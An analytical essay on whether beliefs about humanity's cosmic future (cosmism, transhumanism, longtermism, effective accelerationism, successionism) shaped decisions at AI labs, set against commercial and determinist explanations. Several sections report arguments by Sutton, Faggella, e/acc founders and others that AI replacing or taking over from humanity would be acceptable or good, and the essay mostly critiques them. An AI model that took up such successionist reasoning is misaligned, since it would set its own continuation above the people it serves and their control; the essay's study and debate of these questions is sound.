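# How beliefs about humanity's cosmic future have shaped decisions at AI labs

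## The beliefs and what each implies for building AI

A cosmic value ideology holds that most of what matters lies in the far future of intelligence in the universe, and draws conclusions from this about what to do now. Some of the people who founded, funded and staffed the leading artificial intelligence companies hold one of several such views. Some hope that intelligence will spread to the stars, or that human beings will merge with their machines, and a few would be content to see machines inherit the world. Others worry mainly that humanity will destroy itself before any of this can happen. Whether these beliefs changed what the companies did is disputed. The rival, commercial explanation is that the companies' decisions came from profit, competition and the need for capital, and that the stated beliefs merely justify them. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what each belief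 is and what, if anything, it implies for someone who builds AI.

The companies discussed here all aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, and Shane Legg, a theorist of machine intelligence, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Google, then run by its co-founder Larry Page, bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, of Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, launched OpenAI in 2015 with the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Altman became its chief executive and Sutskever its chief scientist. Musk left in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, and his sister Daniela left to found Anthropic in 2021. The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder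 of PayPal, backed DeepMind early, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, backed both DeepMind and Anthropic. Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for a while jokingly called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. The word plays on TESCREAL, a critical label that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use for seven of these movements. Torres (2023) tells the story of the label in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*.

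### From the common task to mind children

The oldest of these beliefs comes from Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian who taught that humanity had one "common task". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* describes this task as the physical resurrection of all the dead by future science. The reunited families would then populate other planets, according to Google Arts & Culture. Fedorov based this duty on kinship. Each living person, in a translation that Mormon transhumanists reproduce in *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, is "a son of all the deceased fathers" and owes them their lives back. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), who had studied in Fedorov's library as a young man, worked out the rocket equation and added a harsher ethic. In his essays of the 1920s, he argued that all atoms can feel, so what counts is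 how happy the arrangement of matter makes them. He concluded that advanced beings do right to spread through space and painlessly end the lower, suffering forms of life they find there.

Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky had a view on building minds, but their versions of cosmism, the belief that intelligence has a calling to spread through and transform the universe, have different implications for it. Fedorov wanted the living to resurrect the dead. Delay would not permanently deprive the dead of anything, but the extinction of their descendants would end the task for everybody, so a follower of Fedorov has reason to be careful. Tsiolkovsky's ethic gives human beings no protected place.

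Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley gave the word its modern sense in 1957, when he wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Around 1990 the philosopher Max More gave transhumanism a programme, which he called extropianism after "extropy", a word made up as the opposite of entropy to mean a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity to grow. Extropians valued boundless expansion, self-transformation and spontaneous order, the kind that markets produce without a planner. Because ageing kills people every day, transhumanism favours building AI sooner. On safety, More later proposed a "proactionary principle", under which anyone who wants to forbid a technology must account for what would be lost by forbidding it. In this view, control belongs to individuals,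 who keep it by becoming the superior beings themselves.

Thiel recently expressed the same belief in a widely noticed interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which Torres (2025) quotes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then answered yes. He added that changing one's clothes or sex organs did not go far enough, and that people should be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies. This part of his answer is standard transhumanism, in which humanity survives by turning into something else, though his hesitation could be read as a willingness to let humanity die out.

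Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, saw machines as humanity's heirs. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he argued roughly that humans inherit through both genes and culture, and that culture now changes far faster. Once machines can carry and improve the culture unaided, genes will have nothing left to contribute, and competition will favour the machines. Moravec still considered the machines our offspring in the sense that matters, because they will have learned what they know from us. He thought we should treat them as parents treat children who surpass them, by giving them every advantage and retiring. He meant the retirement literally, with laws and taxes on robot-run companies to pay for it, at least for a time. The analogy with parents is the weak point of the argument, because children share their parents' nature and for the most part love them, and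 the premise about culture doesn't guarantee that either will be true of a machine.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, described a gentler prospect. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would merge with their machines around 2045 and that the combined intelligence would go on to saturate the matter of the universe. Humans would not hand the future over to machines, because they would be part of the intelligence that expands. He opposed broad bans on dangerous technologies and preferred narrow limits and investment in defences.

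Two AI researchers revived the word cosmism. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis predicted a war that would kill billions, fought between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He sided with the Cosmists after much wavering. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI after Legg suggested it, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Its values are joy, growth and choice, and it leaves people free to join the expansion or stay as they are. Goertzel has mostly wanted AGI to be built soon and controlled by many people, but in 2012 he explored the idea of an "AI nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would watch over humanity and hold back anything stronger until people understood it better. A cosmist can therefore favour delay, and even consider giving up a good deal of human control to get it.

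### Longtermism and the arithmetic of delay

Effective altruism began at Oxford around 2009 as a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Its first causes were poverty and disease. Some of its members came to believe that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, a view they call longtermism. This led them to work on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The argument that did the most to connect these ideas predates the movement and comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford and a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association.

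*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds about 10¹³ stars. With molecular-scale engineering, an advanced civilisation might use each star to power 10⁴² computing operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸ simulated human minds at a time. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Even if simulations are not people and only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

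Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than haste, even though the argument so far implies that bringing colonisation forward by one second would seem to outdo almost any other good deed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people now alive could cause would last for years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future's value, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. By this reasoning, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

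A simple expected-value calculation reproduces the figure. If a settled future yields the same value every year for *T* years, and *p* is the chance of reaching it, its expected value is proportional to *pT*. A delay of *d* years that raises *p* by one percentage point changes this to (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*), which is an improvement if *d* is less than 0.01*T*/(*p* + 0.01). For a future of one billion years, raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent justifies waiting up to ten million years, and raising it from 49 to 50 per cent justifies up to twenty million. A ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a hundred million. For given probabilities, the acceptable delay depends only on the length of the future, because the estimate of 10²⁹ lives per second multiplies both sides of the comparison equally.

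Bostrom therefore concludes that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian, with speed far behind. The implications for human control are less obvious. A longtermist cannot want to stop AI development for ever, since a civilisation that never expands has also lost its potential. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI, seem to want superintelligence (AI far beyond any human mind) built after some very long delay. Nobody can measure a risk of one part in a hundred million, either. The maxim influences only people who already have a view about which actions make catastrophe less likely, and people who accept all the arithmetic can disagree completely about that.

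### Effective accelerationism

The most direct opposition to this way of thinking came from social media. In May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous Twitter user, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) explained the reasoning behind e/acc.

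They begin with work by the physicist Jeremy England, according to which matter under a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They take this to mean that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their view, life does this by copying itself, and intelligence does it faster. They also count capitalism, which shifts resources towards the organisations that use them best, as a form of intelligence. The movement aims to help this process along and to follow the "will of the universe", a phrase Tsiolkovsky used as the title of a 1928 essay.

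For e/acc, the implication is to build AI fast and let the market determine its uses. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues against regulation partly on the ground that society is a chaotic system no central authority can observe well enough to steer, and partly on the ground that rules suppress the variety that adaptation needs. e/acc is blunter than transhumanism about human control. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and its founders expect that consciousness will have to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. They dismiss the worry that these successors might be intelligent but feel nothing, arguing that such "zombies" would lose out in evolution to conscious minds.

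The argument has a familiar flaw, in that physics making an outcome likely is no reason to want it. One reader replied under the post with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The claim about zombies is also an assertion, since whether consciousness gives any competitive advantage is an important open question. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object instead to the trust in markets, which they think amounts to running 21st-century technology on an 18th-century economic system. That criticism applies to the politics of e/acc rather than the physics. A person could reject the thermodynamics and still believe that regulators know too little to make AI safer, which is the part of the doctrine that matters most for policy.

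### Successionism

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium of successionists, where former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI could simply be a tool. Larry Page may be an early example of a successionist. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page calling digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

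Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), has given the argument its most orderly form. He laid it out in 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

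By this reasoning, succession by AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. In Sutton's account, the universe has gone from dust to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things that can themselves design. He thinks people should be proud of this, and that they can choose whether to regard the machines as offspring or strangers.

The four steps are plausible, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, granted all of them, but they do not justify pride in humanity's successors. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, so kinship with one's successors is no comfort if their values are vile. Sutton agreed that some successions would be bad, which leaves room for trying to bring about a good one, but he is wary of the attempt. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as one wants, and the abstract of his *The future of AI* warns against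 centralised control based on fear. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. But Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and that condition, taken seriously, is a strong objection to building humanity's replacement without asking humanity.

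Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the symposium, cares most about the quality of the successor. The series that includes Faggella's *Joscha Bach* is about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He calls such an intelligence a worthy successor and thinks the purpose of AGI is to create one. He values "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, glosses as something like the spark of life. In his view, humans carry it for now and have a duty to create a species that carries more, then step aside. This gives no reason to hurry, because he would consider an unconscious machine that wiped out humanity and achieved nothing further a disaster, and he has argued for international coordination to keep a race from producing one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* the psychiatrist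 Scott Alexander sets similar conditions. He thinks a successor should be conscious, consist of distinct individuals and care about things like art and philosophy. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips would study physics because physics helps with paperclips, but it might never take an interest in music.

Other people reach similar positions for different reasons. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and must be preserved, and they consider an artificial successor only if extinction looms anyway. Forethought, a research group with roots in longtermism, has published an argument for handing major decisions to AIs that reflect on and revise their values, because a future locked into roughly today's values would probably miss almost everything worth having. By November 2026 there was a word for voluntary handover to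 AI, "handoverism", which Parekh (2026) traces through Silicon Valley in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want to build new beings to displace us from people, including Altman, who want to become the new beings by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argues that the usual vocabulary hides the main point, which is that ordinary humans would not last long in either world. The distinction is useful, but the conclusion depends on a forecast that posthumans would find people useless and in the way. A transhumanist can reject that forecast without contradicting his own values. It is also often hard to tell which group a speaker belongs to. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small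 program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. The metaphor suggests this, since a bootloader's work is soon over, but Musk did not say in that sentence what should happen to people afterwards.

### What an accelerationist has to deny

Someone who wants what Bostrom wanted in 2003, a universe full of worthwhile lives, can change one premise in his case for putting safety first and conclude that speed should come first.

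Bostrom himself has changed the premise about whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* he had already considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares about people who exist or will exist anyway and sees no loss in lives that never begin. If nobody now alive will see the cosmic future, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of them, a terrible loss but one comparable to poverty or disease. If they have even a one per cent chance of living to see that future, they would gain enormously if it arrived before they died, so speed has to be weighed against safety.

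In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy. People today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence brought medicine good enough to hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability *x* that everyone dies, would then raise life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. However, the threshold only considers average life expectancy. A patient might reasonably refuse an operation with a 96 per cent risk, because the average goes up even though everybody almost certainly dies.

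In Bostrom's fuller models, safety can improve with time. The best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, or pointless if it is very slow. For many settings he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He does not retract his 2003 paper, and explains in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set the impersonal analysis aside for future work.

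Discounting the future has an even more drastic effect on the 2003 sum. Bostrom assumed that a good life counts the same whenever it occurs. Let value shrink instead by three per cent for each year that it lies ahead, a common rate in economics, and the percentage point of safety that justified ten million years of waiting justifies about four months. At even odds of survival it justifies eight. (In the 2026 models, which count only existing people, the same discount tends to lengthen the wait, because it shrinks the centuries to be gained more than the years at risk. It shortens the wait only if life after AGI would be much better than life now.)

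An accelerationist can also accept the values and dispute the facts. The comparison between delay and safety assumes that delay increases safety. If e/acc is right that no authority can steer the process, it doesn't, and only the first half of Bostrom's argument remains, that 10²⁹ lives are lost with every second of delay. Delay may also be dangerous in itself. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Bostrom cites, humanity passes through a "time of perils" when it is rich enough to build doomsday weapons but too poor to spend heavily on protection. In this model, faster growth shortens that period and can improve the odds of survival, even while it raises the risk in the near term.

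For someone who shares Bostrom's values, whether a machine takeover counts as failure depends on whether the AI successors would be conscious. Bostrom defined existential risk in 2003 as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which does not mention human beings, and his larger estimate already consisted of minds in computers. A reader who believes that AI successors would be conscious and live well can therefore regard a takeover as another way of reaching the future Bostrom values. If the successors would not be conscious, the same takeover is the worst outcome on his scale.

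Two people who agree on values, the facts about AI and what counts as a disaster can still make opposite decisions about building AGI if they disagree about what rivals will do. Suppose both think AGI is more likely than not to go well, but dangerous in careless hands. One declines to build it because they expect everyone to slow down if careful people hold back, while the other founds a company to build it because they expect careless people to go ahead regardless.

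## What would show that belief shaped a decision

A belief shaped a decision if the person would have decided differently without it, other things being equal. A founder's beliefs alone do not explain why an AI company exists, because the same beliefs can lead one person to found a company and another to stay away. Nobody can rerun the founding of OpenAI with founders who lacked these beliefs, so researchers have to weigh competing explanations. The main ones are that the beliefs drove the companies, that money did, that the beliefs only determined who went to work there, and that somebody would have built the technology whatever anyone believed.

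### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who deplore these beliefs, make the fullest argument that they mattered. Gebru is a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in a dispute over the risks of language models and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. In their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they begin by asking why so many researchers treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence. Engineers can test a system with a defined use against that use, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification, so, according to the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, nobody can properly test it for safety.

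Gebru and Torres argue that a bundle of seven movements made artificial general intelligence a goal. The movements are transhumanism, extropianism, cosmism, effective altruism, longtermism, singularitarianism (which expects self-improving machines to cause an abrupt break in history) and rationalism (a community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason). Jaiswal (2025) reports in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they read what leading figures had written, collected investigative reporting on projects and money, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

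Much of their evidence is that the same people appear in several movements. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, helped to found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Goertzel wrote the cosmist manifesto and co-edited the first book on AGI. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres, Gebru recalls concluding from Goertzel's writings that the link was direct, because he wanted AGI in order to create posthumans. She also sees the history of the labs as a series of alarms, in which wealthy believers funded DeepMind, took fright when Google bought it, and started OpenAI. In her account, some of OpenAI's staff then decided that it had strayed too far and left to found Anthropic.

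The sequence of events is roughly right, but more than one motive could explain it. Gebru herself says that Musk panics whenever he cannot control a company that is trying to build AGI, and a businessman with no beliefs about humanity's cosmic future might react the same way.

The thesis is also more modest than its critics sometimes suppose. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these views. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres concedes that profit drives Microsoft and Google, but calls the bundle "no less integral" to explaining the race. On this reading, the race depended on both the beliefs and the money. The claim is most persuasive for the years around 2010, when AGI was a fringe subject and nobody had a product to sell. Gebru remembers that many people in the field laughed at Musk's early warnings.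 Anyone who paid for AGI research then either had a reason other than profit or held a very unusual view of where profits would come from.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to two waves of eugenics. The first wave, followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, hoped to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second, from the 1990s, hoped to alter people within a single generation through genetic engineering. Julian Huxley connects the two. He gave transhumanism its modern meaning and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres also find the old prejudices among living members, citing a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list (he has apologised, though not to Torres's satisfaction), support for Charles Murray, a political scientist notorious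 for his claims about race and intelligence, and a general preoccupation with IQ.

Huxley's presidency is documented, but the origins of a belief are weak evidence about why somebody made a decision in 2015. People can hold a belief without sharing the motives of the man who named it, and a prejudiced person may build AGI for money rather than out of prejudice. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* also claims that these attitudes result in systems that harm marginalised groups. The harm may well be real, but attributing it to the attitudes would require comparing these systems with others whose makers do not share them.

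James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, reject the TESCREAL grouping altogether. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they object that it combines philosophies that contradict one another and relies on guilt by association. They disputed the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) and discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism".

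Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants more of the thesis. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and equal laws would stand out to a medieval peasant more than their disagreements. Brennan thinks the mistake is to assume that everyone who takes part in a conversation believes its premises. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no wish to become posthuman.

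Torres responds in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) that "family disputes can be vicious," but that the two sides still share almost everything else. What they share may explain why Yudkowsky and Andreessen both consider AGI the most important subject in the world, but it cannot explain why Yudkowsky wants to stop it and Andreessen wants to speed it up. A label that covers both men would fit almost any decision an AI company made, so explaining a particular decision requires a narrower belief, as well as what the person thought about risk and rivals.

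The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the thesis ignores many other strands in the history of AI. This is a problem even for the claim about AGI as a goal, because the scientists who proposed the field's founding workshop in 1955 already hoped that machines could simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the Extropians. Gebru sees undertones of eugenics in that generation too, but if she is right, the ambition came from something older than the bundle.

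### Money and marketing

The commercial explanation is that the leaders of AI labs do what anyone running such a company would have to do. Training a leading model costs enormous sums, and investors expect correspondingly large returns. The promise of AGI can justify almost any valuation, because a machine that does most intellectual work would have most of the economy as its market. Talk of a mission costs little and attracts researchers who could earn as much elsewhere. When a principle starts to cost a company a lot of money, the company must drop it or lose ground to a competitor that will.

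SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, listed its shares in June 2026. Maréchal (2026) writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that a major part of its pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. Maréchal calls this hype, but thinks it rests on beliefs that have spread well beyond the fringes of the industry. The pitch alone doesn't show whether the people making it believed the claim, because they would have made much the same pitch if they only wanted to sell shares.

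Some critics go further and say the warnings of extinction are themselves marketing. A product that might end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying, and legislators busy with a hypothetical superintelligence may neglect the harm that existing products do. Gebru now makes a similar argument in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), where she says that Musk, Altman and Amodei market unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asks whether the apocalyptic story is a scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

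The sales-technique explanation is in some tension with the TESCREAL thesis, because the thesis requires believers and a sales technique works just as well without them. Gebru had suggested a way to combine the two in her conversation with Torres. Longtermism suits billionaires, she said, because they can follow it by trying to save humanity, without giving up their fortunes or attending to the people they exploit. The believers could then be sincere even if the belief succeeded because it was convenient.

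The usual reply to the claim that warnings about AI are marketing is that most large technology companies play the danger down, though they too would have reason to spread fear if it sold AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than anyone, compared the technology to a microwave oven. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think Facebook's AI work would harm the world.

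This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the industry as a whole invented the danger, but it is less convincing for the start-ups. Microsoft and Nvidia already had customers. A new laboratory with no product, competing with Google for researchers, had more to gain from claiming that only it could be trusted with a dangerous technology. If its warnings were advertising, they should be strongest while the company is short of money and staff, and should weaken once it has both and begins to fear regulation. But a sincere warning might also weaken if the person who gave it had since learned something reassuring about AI.

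### Who ends up at the labs

Belief could also determine who works at the labs without affecting what they do there. Suppose only people who think AGI is possible and important apply to an AGI company, but once hired they respond to salaries, deadlines and competitors as anyone else would. Everyone making decisions there would be a believer, yet a sceptic in the same job would make the same decisions. Investors may strengthen this effect. If they prefer founders who show conviction, the founders the public hears about will be unusually fervent, even if their fervour doesn't affect their decisions after they are funded.

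The shared conferences, offices and funders that Gebru and Torres describe are as consistent with this account as with theirs. Selection is still a way that belief influences labs, and perhaps a large one. If only a believer would have founded an AGI company in 2010, there would have been no such company without the belief. But we could then infer very little from a believer's presence at the company about why it later launched a product or changed its legal form.

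Working in AI can also shape what people believe. Gebru says that AI researchers could once avoid the believers, but that this became impossible as the believers came to the forefront of the field's funding. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that most people who make AI more capable know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. He therefore expects ideas that ease this conflict to spread whether or not they are true, especially among people close to AGI development. His main example is successionism, but he also lists more ordinary justifications, such as that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

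One reader objected that somebody could write much the same essay about belief in AI safety, and that it is wrong to offer psychological explanations for opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of belief in doom. The objection is fair, but it makes the problem broader, because people could have adopted any belief that flatters them after choosing the career it seems to explain.

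### Someone will build it anyway

Technological determinists think the founders' beliefs hardly matter, because the technology would have arrived anyway. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded a start-up to automate work, write in an essay Kulveit quotes that people can speed up the technological revolution themselves or leave it to somebody else, but cannot prevent it. The history of the telephone gives this view some support, since Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one on the same day in 1876. Once chips and data are cheap enough, several groups will probably find the same way to build a powerful AI system, and the founders' philosophy will affect little beyond which company builds it.

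An essay in The Immanent Frame calls determinism a "genius marketing tool of enchantment" and argues that whether resistance is futile is a social and political problem. Resistance has worked before. Scientists have cloned monkeys, but nobody is known to have cloned a human being, largely because governments and scientists decided against it. Even if AGI is inevitable, the people who build it may still decide when it arrives, who controls it and how carefully they test it. Believing in determinism can also affect their decisions, because a founder who thinks AGI is coming regardless has a reason to join the race. If enough founders think this way, they will create the race they expected.

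### Four tests

Evidence favours one of these explanations only if the others would make it less likely. Suppose that nine in ten sincere founders publish an essay about humanity's future, and that eight in ten founders who care only about money do so too. Such an essay then multiplies the odds that its author is sincere by 9/8, which is hardly worth knowing. Four questions tend to produce better evidence:

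1. Did the belief come before the decision?
2. Did the person voice it in private as well as in public?
3. Was the decision costly, in that it gave up money, speed or control?
4. Did comparable actors without the belief decide otherwise?

A belief that someone adopted after a decision cannot have caused it. The date of the belief should come from a document written at the time, because founders tend to retell their origins to fit how things turned out. The belief must also favour the decision over the alternatives. An early interest in the far future is weak evidence unless the person also said what they thought followed from it.

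Private statements can be better evidence of belief than public ones because they are less likely to be marketing. A founder who writes about extinction in a diary has no one to persuade, but the same words in an email to a rich donor or a hesitant recruit may be part of a pitch. Executives also know that a court may one day read their emails. A private remark that contradicts the public account is therefore usually more informative than one that repeats it.

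The most useful decisions for separating belief from profit are those where the two conflicted, because leaders expected at the time that acting on their belief would cost the company money. If either motive would have been enough on its own, removing one would have changed nothing, so even proof that the leaders were sincere would not show that belief made the difference. A company may also give up revenue for other reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit or the hope of attracting cautious customers. A profitable decision is not evidence against belief, since a believer can also make money.

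The comparison with other companies is most relevant to determinism and selection. If a company whose leaders lack the belief does the same thing under the same pressures, the belief was probably unnecessary. If it does something else, belief is only one possible reason, because the few leading AI companies also differ in age, wealth and ownership. Companies also copy one another. If a company of believers publishes a safety policy and customers begin to expect one from every company, its competitors will soon have policies too, and a comparison will show no difference even though belief started the practice.

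### An invented case

Larch, an imaginary AI company, finishes a model at the start of March and announces that it will hold the model back until September for safety tests. Its founder, Ines Roth, explains publicly that humanity's whole future is at stake. The model would have earned $20 million a month, so the delay appears to cost $120 million.

Eight years earlier, Roth wrote a blog post arguing that no lab should release a model before finishing its tests, because extinction would end humanity's chance of reaching the stars. She held this belief before she made the decision, and it is specific enough to favour it. A lawsuit later reveals her emails. In one, she tells her sister, who has no stake in the company, that the unfinished tests keep her awake. In another, she reminds her finance director that the data centre they need to run the model will not open until July. The first email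 suggests that she meant what she said in public. The second shows that acting on her belief costs Larch less than it appears to, since the company could have sold nothing for the first four months anyway and so loses only two months of sales, or $40 million.

Two competitors of similar size finish similar models that spring, and neither has a leader with any views about the far future. One releases its model on the day its own data centre opens. The other waits two months longer because its insurer insists on more tests. The first competitor's choice suggests that a company in Larch's position would ordinarily have released the model in July. The second competitor's reason for waiting was unrelated to the far future, so it matters whether Larch's insurer made the same demand. If it did not, Roth's belief is the best explanation for the last two months of the delay. Her belief does not explain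 the first four months, and we still would not know why she built the model at all, because her beliefs and her investors both gave her reason to build it.

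## What lab leaders have written in public

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He did not yet have an AI company to promote. The belief he professed might explain his later decision to help found OpenAI, but it is not a reason to choose that over the alternatives, and in his posts that year he mainly called for regulation.

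Lab leaders wrote their better-known essays later, when they already had staff to recruit and investors to satisfy. The essays are still the fullest record of what each leader says he wants and when he publicly changed his mind.

### Altman, from merging to limits

In 2017 Altman argued in *The Merge* that people and machines had already begun to merge, since phones control what we do and search engines determine what we think. He expected people to build things smarter than themselves unless they destroyed themselves first. In his view, two species that both want to be dominant "on the planet and beyond" will come into conflict, so the best outcome is for them to become one team. Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. His position is transhumanist and treats succession by machines as the outcome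 to avoid. He doubted that anyone could stop the process and called for worldwide coordination, but did not specify what it should involve.

Musk tweeted in 2014 that he hoped humanity was not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence, but feared it increasingly was. When he used the metaphor approvingly in October 2026, he already had his own AI business. The change in tone suited his new position, though he may also have accepted a future he thought he could not prevent.

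Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* contends that even Altman's good outcome, a merge, entails the complete disappearance of humanity. That depends on what a merge is. Altman's own examples range from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and the latter would not cause extinction. His interest in the electrodes has lasted. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* connects the 2017 post with his brain-interface start-up. The company had a reported valuation of $850 million before it had fully launched, so the venture is hardly a sacrifice for a belief.

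By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and Altman had become more reassuring. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he says that "the takeoff has started" but that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant. He mentions space colonisation once, saying it might begin a year after AI solves high-energy physics. The merge "happens slowly", with some people choosing to "plug in", and he no longer mentions the rival species he wrote about in 2017. He asks the world first to solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, though he does not suggest how anyone would know it had been solved. He then wants superintelligence to be made cheap and widely available.

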